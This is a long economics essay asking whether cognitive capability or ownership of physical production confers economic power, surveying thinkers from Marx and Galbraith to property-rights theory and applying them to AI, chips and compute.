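# Intelligence or Control of Production: Which Limits Economic Power, and What This Means for Concentration Under AI

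## What it means for an input to limit economic power

Some people hold that economic power goes to whoever has the most cognitive capability, meaning the best planning, design, research and management, whether people or machines supply it. Others hold that it goes to whoever owns or controls the factories, machines, energy, materials and chips needed to turn any plan into goods.

Economic power is the ability to decide what an economy produces, who receives it and on what terms others may take part. Writers have argued about its source since at least the nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence has made the argument more important, because firms can now pay for machines to do a growing range of cognitive work.

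Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: which input limits output, which input earns the most, and who can withhold an input or command its use. The answers often differ, but people regularly answer one question and draw conclusions about another.

### Ten planes and six pilots

An input is the binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output but more of the other inputs would not. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei used the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, when he asked what would hold intelligence back once machines made it plentiful. If an airfield has ten planes and six pilots, and each flight takes one of each, it can make six flights. A seventh pilot would add a flight, but an eleventh plane would not, because four planes are already idle. Pilots are therefore the binding constraint.

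Suppose an airfield has ten planes and six pilots, and each sortie takes one plane and one pilot. Training four more pilots raises the number of sorties from six to ten. If an eleventh pilot joins, that pilot has no plane to fly, and only another plane can add a sortie. The limiting input has changed from pilots to planes, even though the number of planes has not changed. Which input limits output depends on the proportions in which an economy holds its inputs.

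Development economists use the phrase in much the same way. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that governments of poorer countries choose among reforms by ranking obstacles according to how much welfare would rise directly if each were eased slightly. The most conspicuous obstacle may rank low. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily, they point out, would gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms have no investments worth borrowing for. Their ranking works for small changes from a country's current position. A hundredfold increase in cognitive capability would be a large change, after which an input that had hardly mattered could become the binding one.

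A stricter test applies over longer periods. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless that work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Its candidates include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. It lists crafts and hospitality as possibly "supplementary", meaning that the economy could keep growing while the amount of such work stayed the same. Whether an input is scarce this year therefore doesn't determine whether growth over a century depends on it.

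Pay follows scarcity only when owners compete. Suppose each sortie earns 100, a pilot would stay in the job for 30, and fuel and upkeep cost nothing. Ten different people own the ten planes. With six pilots, four planes earn nothing, and their owners would each rather lease them for 5 than leave them idle. The fee for a plane drops towards zero, and the pilots keep nearly the whole 100. About 70 of that is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep an input in use. With eleven pilots, one has no plane and offers to fly for a little over 30, so the owners collect close to 70 a sortie. Rent can arise because an input happens to be scarce or because people keep it scarce. The original six pilots, for example, would have had a good reason to want the flying school closed, since new pilots would compete with them for planes.

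Knowing which input limits output doesn't settle who has power. Six pilots limit output to six sorties whether they are independent or in one union, but they bargain differently. Suppose one owner has all ten planes and owes 200 a day in loan payments. If one independent pilot walks out, the owner still flies five sorties, takes in 500 before wages and looks for a replacement. If the union walks out, the owner takes in nothing and still owes the 200. The union can therefore ask for things that no single pilot could get, such as a say in which missions fly and whom the owner may hire. It might even accept the old wage and use its bargaining power to get those things instead.

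With ten planes and only six pilots, planes do not limit output, and the owner could lose four of them without losing a sortie. Yet someone who owns all ten can ground every pilot. An extra plane would add nothing to output, but the owner's power comes from being able to withhold the whole fleet. An input that is not scarce can still give its owners control over production if there are few of them and its users have no alternative.

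In whole countries, too, the income an input earns can differ from the power it gives its owners. A factor share is the part of total income that goes to one input, such as labour or capital. The economist Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts capital's share in the developed world at between 20 and 40 percent historically. He argues that if a few people owned most of the capital, political and military power would be worryingly concentrated, but this would not directly make income very unequal unless capital's share were also high.

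### How easily one input replaces another

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes when one can replace the other. For example, an autopilot that steadies the plane complements the pilot, while one that flies the whole mission is a substitute for the pilot.

The elasticity of substitution measures the percentage by which users shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. When it is zero, they cannot shift at all, as on the airfield, where every plane needs exactly one pilot. The scarcer input limits output much more when the elasticity is below 1 than when it is above 1.

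The number matters enormously when one input grows much faster than the other. Take an economy in which intelligence and physical production each start with half of all income, and in which each input earns what one more unit of it would add. Keep physical production fixed and multiply intelligence. With starting output at 100, the economist's standard constant-elasticity model gives these results:

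| Intelligence, as a multiple of the start | Output, elasticity ½ | Income share of intelligence, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 2 | Income share of intelligence, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 182 | 9% | 433 | 76% |
| 100 | 198 | 1% | 3,025 | 91% |

With an elasticity of ½, output never reaches 200 however much intelligence the economy adds, and intelligence's share of income collapses because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. With an elasticity of 2, output keeps growing and nearly all income goes to intelligence. Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve can therefore disagree this much about the economy because they assume different elasticities.

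Computers so far look more like the low-elasticity case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that although computers are everywhere, information technology's share of value added has stayed in the low single digits since the 1980s because prices fell so quickly. He explains this with "weak links": production needs many tasks to go right, so the tasks that are hard to improve stay scarce and earn the high returns. One of his examples is the machines that chipmakers need from the Dutch company ASML. Jones and Tonetti express the idea as an elasticity of substitution among tasks, and in their model weak links are why automation speeds up growth only slowly. This is decent evidence about computers as used so far, but weaker evidence about machines that could take over most of the remaining tasks, since the weak links are by definition the tasks that nobody has yet automated.

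Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI has both effects when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is between 1 and about 3. Above that range, wages stop rising. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. Their proof assumes a competitive economy, in which nobody gains by holding an input back, so the result applies to pay but doesn't address command over production.

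### Compute is on both sides

Machine intelligence blurs the distinction between intelligence and production because it runs on compute, the capacity of chips and data centres to train and run AI systems. Factories make the chips, and data centres need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A company can put a thousand more AI engineers to work on a design only if someone has built and powered the hardware they run on. Compute is therefore both a product of physical production and the source of machine intelligence. Counting it as only one of these partly decides in advance whether intelligence or production limits economic power.

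Restrepo distinguishes intelligence from production more carefully than most. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. Each kind of work requires a certain amount of compute, and better algorithms reduce that amount. Either algorithms or compute can limit automation. If algorithms lag, firms automate a task as soon as a method exists, and wages in that line of work can rise or fall suddenly. If compute lags, the method goes unused until there are enough chips to make it worthwhile, and the change is gradual. For physical work, he expands "compute" to mean a bundle of computation and energy, so the term includes a fair amount of what the other side calls production.

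In Restrepo's long-run case, where every input earns what it adds, a worker earns at most the value of the compute that would replicate their skill. Labour's share of income tends to zero, and most income goes to the owners of computing resources. This seems to support the production side, but it depends on the assumption that nobody owns the recipe, which therefore earns nothing. A company that kept the best recipe secret could charge for it, and would receive some of the income that Restrepo assigns to the owners of compute. His model covers what inputs are paid under competition and doesn't include anyone who can refuse to sell.

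Arguments that intelligence limits economic power often tacitly depend on hardware. According to United Nations University's *From Gold and Grain to Petabytes and Petaflops*, prosperity now depends more on what a nation can compute, store and learn than on its physical possessions. But petaflops measure how fast physical machines calculate, so a nation with more petaflops has more machines or better ones. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, include both intelligence and physical resources in their model of the contest between rival blocs. Its three variables are how advanced a bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc has deployed that AI, and how much hardware and capital it has accumulated. In some scenarios, the best AI directly speeds up further AI progress. In others, wide deployment earns money for the next round of investment, so an early lead in use grows into a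 lead in hardware.

### Two positions and a third

Whoever holds a scarce input can collect rent and set terms until someone builds a way round the shortage, which may take twenty years even if a way exists. The case for intelligence as the limit is strongest if every material shortage is temporary. People designed every mine, plant and chip, and more capable designers could find another material, get more out of the same plant or build a better one. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways at all to speed up or get round most of the obstacles Amodei lists, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on a single topic. The challenge is fair, and hard to answer one obstacle at a time.

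*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, by an AI researcher and an economist (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), makes the most careful case for production as the limit. They argue that physical work changes the world, and that intelligence can at best make that work as efficient as possible. Smarter controllers in a car plant raise throughput and reduce scrap until they reach mechanical and safety limits. Better teaching materials help until the teacher and the classroom become the limit. Because intelligence and physical work are complements, the gain from adding intelligence shrinks towards zero, however fast AI improves.

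The conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Kording and Marinescu borrow from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing. Nobody has measured it for advanced AI and physical production, and Kording and Marinescu say that expecting explosive growth makes sense for someone who thinks the two are substitutes. The conclusion also depends on the physical side staying fixed or growing slowly. If AI could direct the building of new plants and robots quickly, intelligence would be expanding the input that was supposed to limit it.

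Saturation is also a claim about output and wages, and it has implications for power only if somebody can withhold the scarce input. Compact's *Capitalism vs the AI Revolution* argues that because AI is not scarce and its methods are well known, the advantage goes to those who dominate semiconductor supply chains and inputs such as rare-earth minerals. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argues that AI that replaces workers makes human effort matter less relative to other inputs to production, such as factories and data centres, and he expects this to entrench those who are already powerful. Both arguments allow intelligence to remain useful, but they require it to be cheap and available to many while a few hold the other inputs.

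A third possibility is that authority and force decide who controls both intelligence and production. Law can limit output like any other constraint. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* makes roughly this point in reply to Amodei, arguing that progress will be slower because human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints limit it more than he allows. A government's power to command is separate from these constraints. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that the United States government could tax the leading AI laboratories, expropriate them or suppress automation by decree.

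In the airfield example, a government could requisition the planes, draft the pilots or close the airspace without owning a plane or knowing how to fly one. The owner's control of the fleet already depends on police who will remove trespassers from the hangar, and the union's power depends on a law that lets it strike. Even force depends on an input that people can withhold, because the police and the officials who would carry out a seizure have to be willing to obey.

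## Owners, managers and experts, 1867 to 1993

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx traced economic power to ownership of the means of production, meaning the land, buildings, machines and materials that people need in order to work. People who own none of these have to sell their labour to an owner, who decides what they make and keeps the product. In his account, people lead industry because they own capital rather than because they are good at organising work, just as feudal lords had led troops and judged disputes because they held land.

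Marx also argued that a craftsman carries his skill with him, but once a factory builds that skill into machinery, it belongs to the employer. He remarked that capitalists exploit science even though it generally costs them nothing. Production could therefore depend heavily on intelligence while the people who supplied it had no power.

Marx also described a case where ownership did not bring control over workers. Thomas Peel took £50,000 worth of supplies and equipment from England to Western Australia, along with a large party of workers. Land was easy to get there, so the workers left to find their own, and Peel had nobody to fetch him water from the river. Marx concluded that equipment gives its owner command only over people who have no other way to make a living. Later writers who attributed power to managers or experts mostly argued that it was now owners who had no alternative to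 relying on them.

### Engineers and managers

The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought industry could do without its owners. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he described industry as one interlocking system that only its technicians understood. He argued that owners and financiers mostly held output down to keep prices up, and he called this sabotage, a word employers used about their workers. Technicians made up far less than one percent of the population, but he thought a general strike by them would halt industry and quickly end the owners' control.

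Veblen did not expect the strike soon, because he found American engineers docile and well fed. Like the six pilots before they formed a union, each engineer could leave but could not halt production alone. Even an organised strike would have shown only that engineers could halt production together. To direct production afterwards, they would have needed the courts and the police to stop enforcing the owners' claims.

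In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means measured how far owners had lost control of large companies. Of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, they classed 44 percent, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder held enough stock to overrule the managers. Managers proposed the directors and most shareholders signed the proxy forms mailed to them, so the managers in effect chose their own supervisors. Shareholders could collect dividends or sell their stock, but they had no real say in whether a plant opened or closed.

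This was good evidence about who usually made the decisions but weaker evidence about who could make them, because scattered shares still carry votes and anyone who buys enough of them gains control.

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Marxist movement, extended the argument to whole societies. Burnham (1941), in *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution*, complained that nobody had foreseen Stalinism, Nazism or the New Deal, and that both orthodox and Marxist thinkers had simply reaffirmed their principles afterwards. He claimed that capitalism was ending but socialism would not replace it. Instead, the new rulers would be the business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers who effectively controlled production, all of whom he called managers.

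In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell found Burnham's theory very plausible as a description, and thought it explained the previous fifteen years in the Soviet Union better than any other. He then checked Burnham's predictions. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war and to leave the Soviet Union alone until Britain had fallen. He had also expected the Soviet Union to break apart, but by the winter of 1944–45 he was describing it as close to conquering all of Eurasia. Each time, Burnham predicted that whoever was winning when he wrote would keep winning.

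Other critics had objected that Communist Party chiefs, not factory managers, held power in the Soviet Union. Orwell called this a secondary error in Burnham's theory, because he cared mainly about whether oligarchy or democracy would follow capitalism. But the error is serious if the question is where economic power comes from. Soviet factory directors knew how to run their plants, and the Party could still dismiss them or have them shot. Burnham's "managers" included both the people who knew how to run production and the people who could give them orders, so his theory could not separate the power of expertise from the power of command.

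### Galbraith's scarcity rule

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the most developed case for expertise. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he wrote, "Power goes to the factor which is hardest to obtain or hardest to replace." A factor here is a broad input to production, such as land, labour or capital. More exactly, power goes to the factor whose supply responds least when someone offers more for it. The shortage may be natural, or people may create it by controlling the supply, as a union does in a strike.

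To apply the rule, he asked which input lets its owner obtain the others. Before the industrial revolution, a landowner could easily hire labourers and find the small amount of capital that farming required, but someone with money and willing labourers could not so easily get land. Labour was plentiful, so a worker who left was easy to replace. Landowners had also made land scarcer through laws of entail, which kept estates within noble families.

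Land then lost its position because settlers found vast new supplies of it in the Americas, South Africa and Australia, and because new machinery created uses for capital that farming had never offered. Railways, ironworks and textile mills made up a growing part of British output, and whoever could finance them could hire the labour and acquire the land. Industrialists gained political power too. By the middle of the nineteenth century Parliament, which great landed families had dominated, gave way to them and repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices and rents high.

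Galbraith partly admits a problem with his rule when he says that returns on capital in England were low for most of the century and that savers looked abroad for better ones. If capital was that plentiful, the rule alone cannot explain why power passed to English capitalists. He also relies on a second condition, that a large part of production must depend on the input. It also matters who is trying to obtain the input, since capital can be cheap for the country as a whole and still out of reach for a weaver who has none.

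Galbraith argued that by the middle of the twentieth century, large companies had made capital easy to get by supplying it to themselves. Later editions of his book give figures for 1976, when American businesses saved $198 billion and individuals $78 billion. A company that pays for its own expansion doesn't need a lender, who might want a say in how it spends the money. But it can't supply itself with specialists so easily. No one person knows all the metallurgy, chemistry, production, procurement and selling needed to develop a car. Companies therefore take fairly ordinary people, give each one deep knowledge of something narrow, and combine what they know.

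Galbraith called this body of people the technostructure. It runs from the company's leaders down to just above the ordinary workforce, and he thought power had passed to it from the owners of capital. He meant that power lay with the organised group, not with brilliant individuals. He thought good organisation made genius unnecessary, and he credited the moon landings to bureaucracy. A rich person could not simply buy a group of specialists who already knew how to work together.

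Galbraith's argument implies that intelligence limits economic power, but only because he believed organised expertise was scarce. If machines made it cheap, then by the same rule, power would move from the experts to the owners of whatever was then hardest to get. Cheap individual specialists might not be enough to cause this shift, since he thought the scarcity lay in the organisation as a whole.

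He also made an exception for times when companies want to invest more than the economy saves and the central bank raises interest rates to restrain them. Even large firms may then have to give their bankers a say in some decisions.

In a 1967 lecture at the University of Illinois, *Man and the multitude; John Kenneth Galbraith, part two*, Galbraith cited the financial safety of big companies as evidence of how well they controlled their surroundings. None of the hundred largest American industrial corporations had lost money in 1964, and only seven of the largest 500 had. Several academics responded in a recorded discussion, *Man and the multitude; Galbraith discussion, part two*. The economist Robert Eisner compared a company to an orchestra that hardly looks at its conductor because the musicians already play what the conductor wants. Eisner argued that specialists could make their own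 decisions as long as they kept the owners' capital growing. Another speaker imagined an executive earning $150,000 a year running down the hall to ask advice from a chemist earning $12,000, and doubted that the executive was sharing any power, since the executive did the hiring and firing. A third speaker thought land and capital had given power because few people owned them, whether or not they were scarce overall.

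Galbraith replied that the people at the top often only ratify what specialists have already worked out. That is a fair point about how large companies reach decisions, and it would explain why removing an entire engineering department is nearly impossible. But the executive can still replace the chemist. The technostructure has the power Galbraith describes only if its members act together, and he gives little reason to think they would do so against their employer.

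### Knowledge as the main resource

The sociologist Daniel Bell made knowledge central in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He argued that talented tinkerers had founded many of the nineteenth century's industries, whereas newer ones such as computing depended on theoretical science. He expected universities and research institutes to become central institutions and technical skill to become a basis of influence. But he thought the political order would still control society, and he left open who would run that order rather than concluding that scientists would.

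The management writer Peter Drucker went further in *Post-Capitalist Society* (1993). He called knowledge the basic economic resource, ahead of capital, natural resources and labour. Unlike Marx's workers, who needed the employer's machines, knowledge workers, he argued, own what makes them productive and take it with them when they resign. Through their pension funds, employees also owned a large part of American business. Drucker accepted that specialists and organisations depend on each other, because most specialists need an organisation before their knowledge is of any use.

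An engineer with offers from five companies can ask for more money and perhaps more interesting work. But this bargaining power covers only the engineer's own job, not what the company produces. Pension savers have even less say, because fund managers vote and trade the shares for them. Drucker's argument also depends on the knowledge staying in people's heads. When a company can buy or build software that does the engineer's work, the engineer is in much the same position as Marx's craftsman, whose skill had become someone else's property.

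### The takeovers of the 1980s

By the time Drucker's book appeared, takeovers had tested how secure managers were. Financiers in the 1980s learned to borrow most of the price of a large company, partly by selling high-yield "junk" bonds. They offered shareholders well above the market price, took control and replaced the management. The economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan later estimated that nearly half of major American corporations received a takeover offer during the decade.

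Galbraith had seen this danger for medium-sized companies but thought that size protected the largest, such as General Motors, Exxon and IBM. RJR Nabisco, a food and tobacco company, was among the twenty or so largest industrial firms in the United States. In 1988 its chief executive, F. Ross Johnson, tried to buy it with a group of partners. The investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) made a rival offer of about $25 billion. Johnson's group finally bid $112 a share against KKR's $109, but the board judged the offers roughly equal in value and chose KKR's, and Johnson lost his job.

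This counts against Galbraith's conclusion more than his rule. The organisation may well have been as hard to replace as he said, but a buyer could acquire the whole company, replace the people at the top and keep the engineers and sales staff, most of whom had no reason to leave with the old chief executive. Managers had run their companies freely because no one had yet collected enough votes to stop them. From 1986, economists developed formal theories of why owning assets gives this kind of bargaining power.

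The takeovers gave ordinary shareholders a good price for their shares, but control went to the people who could arrange the borrowing. Managers then recovered some of their protection through the law. Delaware's courts upheld "poison pills", which let a board dilute a hostile bidder's stake by selling cheap shares to the other shareholders, and many states passed anti-takeover laws. Hostile bids had become much rarer by the early 1990s.

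Digitopoly (2017), looking back after fifty years, judges Galbraith's worries about corporate power largely wrong. His son, the economist James K. Galbraith, defends him in a foreword to the 2007 edition. He concedes that in 1978 his father still described financiers' power over industry as declining, a year before the Federal Reserve got the chairman who would raise interest rates to around 20 percent. But he objects to critics who treat the later decline of particular companies as proof that those companies never had any power. He also doubts that financiers could govern the companies they had won power over, arguing that a banker who doesn't understand a company's technical work can squeeze or wreck the company but cannot improve it. If he is right, ownership gave financiers a veto over the experts but not the experts' ability to run a company.

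### What happens to profits when the owner dies

Income data can also test these claims. If the scarce input is now in people's heads, the highest incomes should depend more on who receives them than on what those people own. Thomas Piketty has argued that non-human capital remains nearly as indispensable as it was two centuries ago. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, tested this with American tax records that link 11 million private firms to their owners. The firms are "pass-through" businesses, whose profits go directly onto the owners' tax returns. These profits make up a large part of top incomes and could be a return on either the owner's money or the owner's work.

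To tell these apart, they looked at what happened when an owner died early. They found 765 firms in which an owner under 65, with at least a fifth of the firm and an income above $1 million, died between 2005 and 2010, and matched them with 64,612 similar firms whose owners lived. Four years after the death, annual profits per original worker had fallen by about $20,600 relative to the comparison firms, or 54 percent of those firms' average of about $38,400. The average owner who died had held about two-thirds of the firm, so the economists scaled the drop up to 82 percent to estimate the effect of losing all the owners.

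An owner's sudden death could have reduced profits just by disrupting the firm, so Smith and colleagues also studied 5,312 firms whose owners appeared to retire. The estimated fall in profits was again about 82 percent. When an owner aged 75 or over died, profits hardly changed, which makes sense if most such owners had already stopped working. The researchers attributed three-quarters of these profits to the owner's "human capital". On that basis, 67 percent of Americans with incomes above $1 million get most of their income from their own work, compared with 35 percent if only wages count as income from work.

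The results are strong evidence that the typical top earner does not live off shares and rents, but much weaker evidence that intelligence brings power. Smith and colleagues define human capital as everything that leaves with the owner, including reputation, personal connections and the ability to extract rents. By this definition, a car dealer can have a lot of human capital because of the people he or she knows.

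A large fall in profit does not show that an owner was hard to replace, either. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year and its owner draws no salary. The owner retires and hires an equally good manager for $750,000. Profit falls by 75 percent, but sales do not change. Studies in which one chief executive replaces another come closer to Galbraith's question, and those that Smith and colleagues review find effects of 10 to 25 percent on operating profitability.

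The study of deaths and retirements also leaves out ordinary corporations, which earn most of the profits in oil refining, pharmaceuticals and computer manufacturing. Control of plants and materials would probably matter most in those industries. By contrast, a typical business owned by someone in the top 0.1 percent has about 100 employees and $20 million in sales, and might be a car dealership, a drinks distributor or a large law firm.

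### Cognitive ability among Sweden's highest earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied cognitive ability, which is only one part of human capital. They compared the scores of 59,387 Swedish men on the army's compulsory conscription test with their later earnings. Better-paid men had generally scored higher, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed flat at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than roughly 84 percent of men score. The top 1 percent of earners had scored slightly worse than the men just below them in earnings. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for occupational prestige. Among accountants, judges, professors and members of parliament, differences in ability did not match differences in the prestige of their jobs.

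Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as concluding that family resources or luck more likely explain extreme success than ability does. The data fit that explanation, but test scores and wages can't be used to separate luck from ambition, charm or effort. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. The study also measured wages, so an owner who drew a modest salary from his company would count as a modest earner.

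Kording and Marinescu cite the Swedish result to support their view that the returns to intelligence level off. This is weak support, because the study gives the average ability of men at each wage, while their argument depends on the average wage of men at each level of ability. In a normal distribution, about six times as many men score between one and two standard deviations above the mean as score higher than that. If the higher group were three times as likely to reach the best-paid jobs, the lower group would still outnumber them there by two to one. The average score among top earners would then look unremarkable, even though every extra point had improved a man's chances.

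## Why owning assets gives bargaining power: economic theory from 1986

The investors who bought RJR Nabisco could replace its chief executive without knowing how to make biscuits. Economists in the 1980s found this kind of power hard to explain, because an employer can't legally force anyone to work, and a worker who refuses an order loses the employer's business, much as a supplier would. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that a boss has power a customer lacks because the boss owns things the worker needs.

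### What a contract leaves open

In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, and the contract does not mention a second print run. If the book sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, meaning the right to decide everything about an asset's use that a contract has not given away. They treat owning an asset as roughly the same as holding these rights. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so every contract leaves some decisions to the owner.

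The second run will probably go ahead whoever owns the press, because both sides can gain from it. Ownership changes how they divide the gain. Suppose the run would bring in 60 more than it costs. If the printer owns the only suitable press, the publisher might have to give the printer 30. If the publisher owns the press and can hire any competent printer to run it, the publisher keeps nearly all of the 60.

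A publisher who expects to lose half the gain will spend less on publicity beforehand. Buying the press solves that problem, but the printer, now an employee, has less reason to find better ways of printing the publisher's books. No court could enforce a promise by the publisher to interfere only when it would help them both, because the promise concerns decisions that nobody could describe in advance. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's managers more than losing control lowers the productivity of the other firm's managers.

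"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" also distinguishes control from pay. An insurance company may pay commission both to its own employees and to independent agents, but an independent agent owns the list of clients. The agent can offer those clients to a rival insurer, while an employee who leaves has to build a new list, so the two may have very different bargaining power even if they earn the same income.

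### Why an indispensable person should own the asset

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as a single right, the right to keep other people from using an asset. That right alone gives the owner power over people. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the building, the machines and everyone else, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers who will need the machines next year therefore have a reason to please whoever will control access to them then.

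Their example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one customer, a tycoon, values at 240. Nobody else would pay for it, and the chef can't use the skill on another boat. The yacht also has a skipper, who is easy to replace. The three can't write a contract in advance, so they divide the 240 after the chef has paid for the training.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the skipper's permission to use it and the tycoon as a customer. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef never learns the cuisine and the three miss out on a joint gain of 140. If the tycoon owns the yacht, any skipper will do, so the chef and the tycoon get 120 each, which is enough for the chef to train. Although many others could do the skipper's work, owning the yacht would let the skipper demand a third of the value of the chef's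 skill.

The chef would also train if the chef owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can spend 100 learning the history of the local islands, which makes the trip worth another 240 to the tycoon. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face the three-way split and wouldn't make the investment. The chef and the skipper both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, even though the tycoon invests nothing.

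Hart and Moore generalize this to show that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. A person is indispensable if, without them, the asset adds nothing to what anyone else's investment earns. The chef and the skipper have to deal with the tycoon anyway, so they lose no bargaining power when the tycoon owns the yacht, whereas any other owner would be one more person who could refuse a deal. If everyone is indispensable, it makes no difference who owns the asset.

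"Should" here means that this ownership would produce the largest total gain, not that indispensable people usually own what they work with. Hart and Moore assume that people can afford to buy whatever they should own, but few chefs can afford a yacht. Their theory explains the effects of ownership better than it explains who owns what.

The theory also depends on smooth bargaining once the investments are made. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, drops that assumption and finds that some of the theory's central conclusions may no longer hold. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that the model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This gap matters for large companies, where the person who can lock someone out of the building is often a manager with few shares. Grossman and Hart assume that shareholders have control and delegate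 it to the board, which Berle and Means had doubted.

### One factory and several AI suppliers

Hart and Moore divide the joint gain using the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party's share is the amount it adds to the gain when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

Suppose one factory and any one of n interchangeable AI suppliers can together produce 100, and neither side can produce anything alone. The factory owner adds the whole 100 unless they join first, when there is no supplier to work with. The owner comes first in one out of every n + 1 possible orders of joining, and so receives their average contribution of 100n/(n + 1). A supplier adds 100 only if the owner joins first and that supplier joins second, because one supplier is enough.

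| Number of AI suppliers | Factory owner | All suppliers together | Each supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 1.1 |

In every row, output is 100 and production depends equally on AI. The factory owner's share grows only because the owner can do without any particular supplier. This is similar to Galbraith's rule that power goes to whatever is hardest to replace. If the nine suppliers merged, they would receive 50 between them instead of 10, without improving their AI.

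If the roles are reversed, so that one AI supplier faces nine factories that could each use its system, the AI supplier receives 90 and each factory owner about 1.1. In this example, the side without a substitute has the advantage, whether it supplies intelligence or physical production. Whether AI developers or factory owners will have more power therefore depends on how many of each there are and how quickly more could appear.

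The Shapley value probably understates how much the factory owner gains when suppliers compete. Two suppliers that kept undercutting each other would drive their price down to cost and leave the owner with nearly 100, not 67. The Shapley value fits better when suppliers are reluctant to start a price war. Hart and Moore note that their main ideas also hold under several other ways of dividing the gain.

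### Access to people and ideas

Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, also started from incomplete contracts, but they argued that a firm can give people power by regulating who has access to a critical resource, and that this may work better than ownership. The resource may be a machine, an idea or a talented person, and access means being able to use the machine, learn the details of the idea or work closely with the person. Someone with access can specialise and become hard for the firm to replace.

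They give two reasons why access can work better than ownership. An employee gains power from access only by learning something useful, while an owner can hold up a project without having learned anything. Ownership can also discourage people from specialising. An owner who could take the asset elsewhere has a reason to stay useful to many possible partners, because that improves the owner's bargaining position with the current one.

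*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by Rajan and Zingales, uses the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi to illustrate the power of people. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. These colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. The shareholders kept all their legal rights but lost a sizeable portion of the firm.

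The case shows that owning a firm is worth little when its most important resource is a person who can resign. This is consistent with Hart and Moore, whose rule would have made Saatchi the owner if he really was indispensable.

Rajan and Zingales thought that easier finance had made this problem more common. If a team of managers can raise money and buy the same equipment, their employer can't keep them by owning the plant. Rajan and Zingales cite a finding that 71 percent of the Inc 500, a list of fast-growing young American firms, had founders who exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer. The figure covers only firms that succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often such departures succeed. It is also weak evidence about industries such as oil refining, where a departing team would need billions of dollars.

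Owners can respond by selling every product under a shared brand, which a team loses by leaving, or by paying people in shares that they forfeit if they leave early. A firm can also innovate so fast that whatever a departing team knows is soon out of date. Rajan and Zingales think the directors at Saatchi should have been involved much earlier in deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients.

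An AI model is a critical resource that, unlike an employee, can't leave the company that owns it. The company can copy the model and decide who may use it, so Hart and Moore's account of machines applies more easily to the model than to the people whose work it might replace. The researchers who know how to build the next model can still leave, so the Saatchi case is a better comparison for them.

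### How EMI lost the scanner market

*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why a firm whose innovation is in demand often benefits less from it than customers, imitators and other firms do. Teece argues that an invention earns nothing without complementary assets, such as a factory suited to it or a sales and repair network. When the invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns these assets.

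The classic case in *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the article, is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into cross-sectional pictures of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI, a British company best known for records, developed it and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973 and did well at first, but it lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. General Electric, which entered later, did much better.

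Hospitals buying such a complicated machine needed training and quick repairs. General Electric already sold them X-ray equipment and had people who could provide both, while EMI had to build an American medical business almost from nothing. EMI's patents did not keep competitors out long enough for it to do that.

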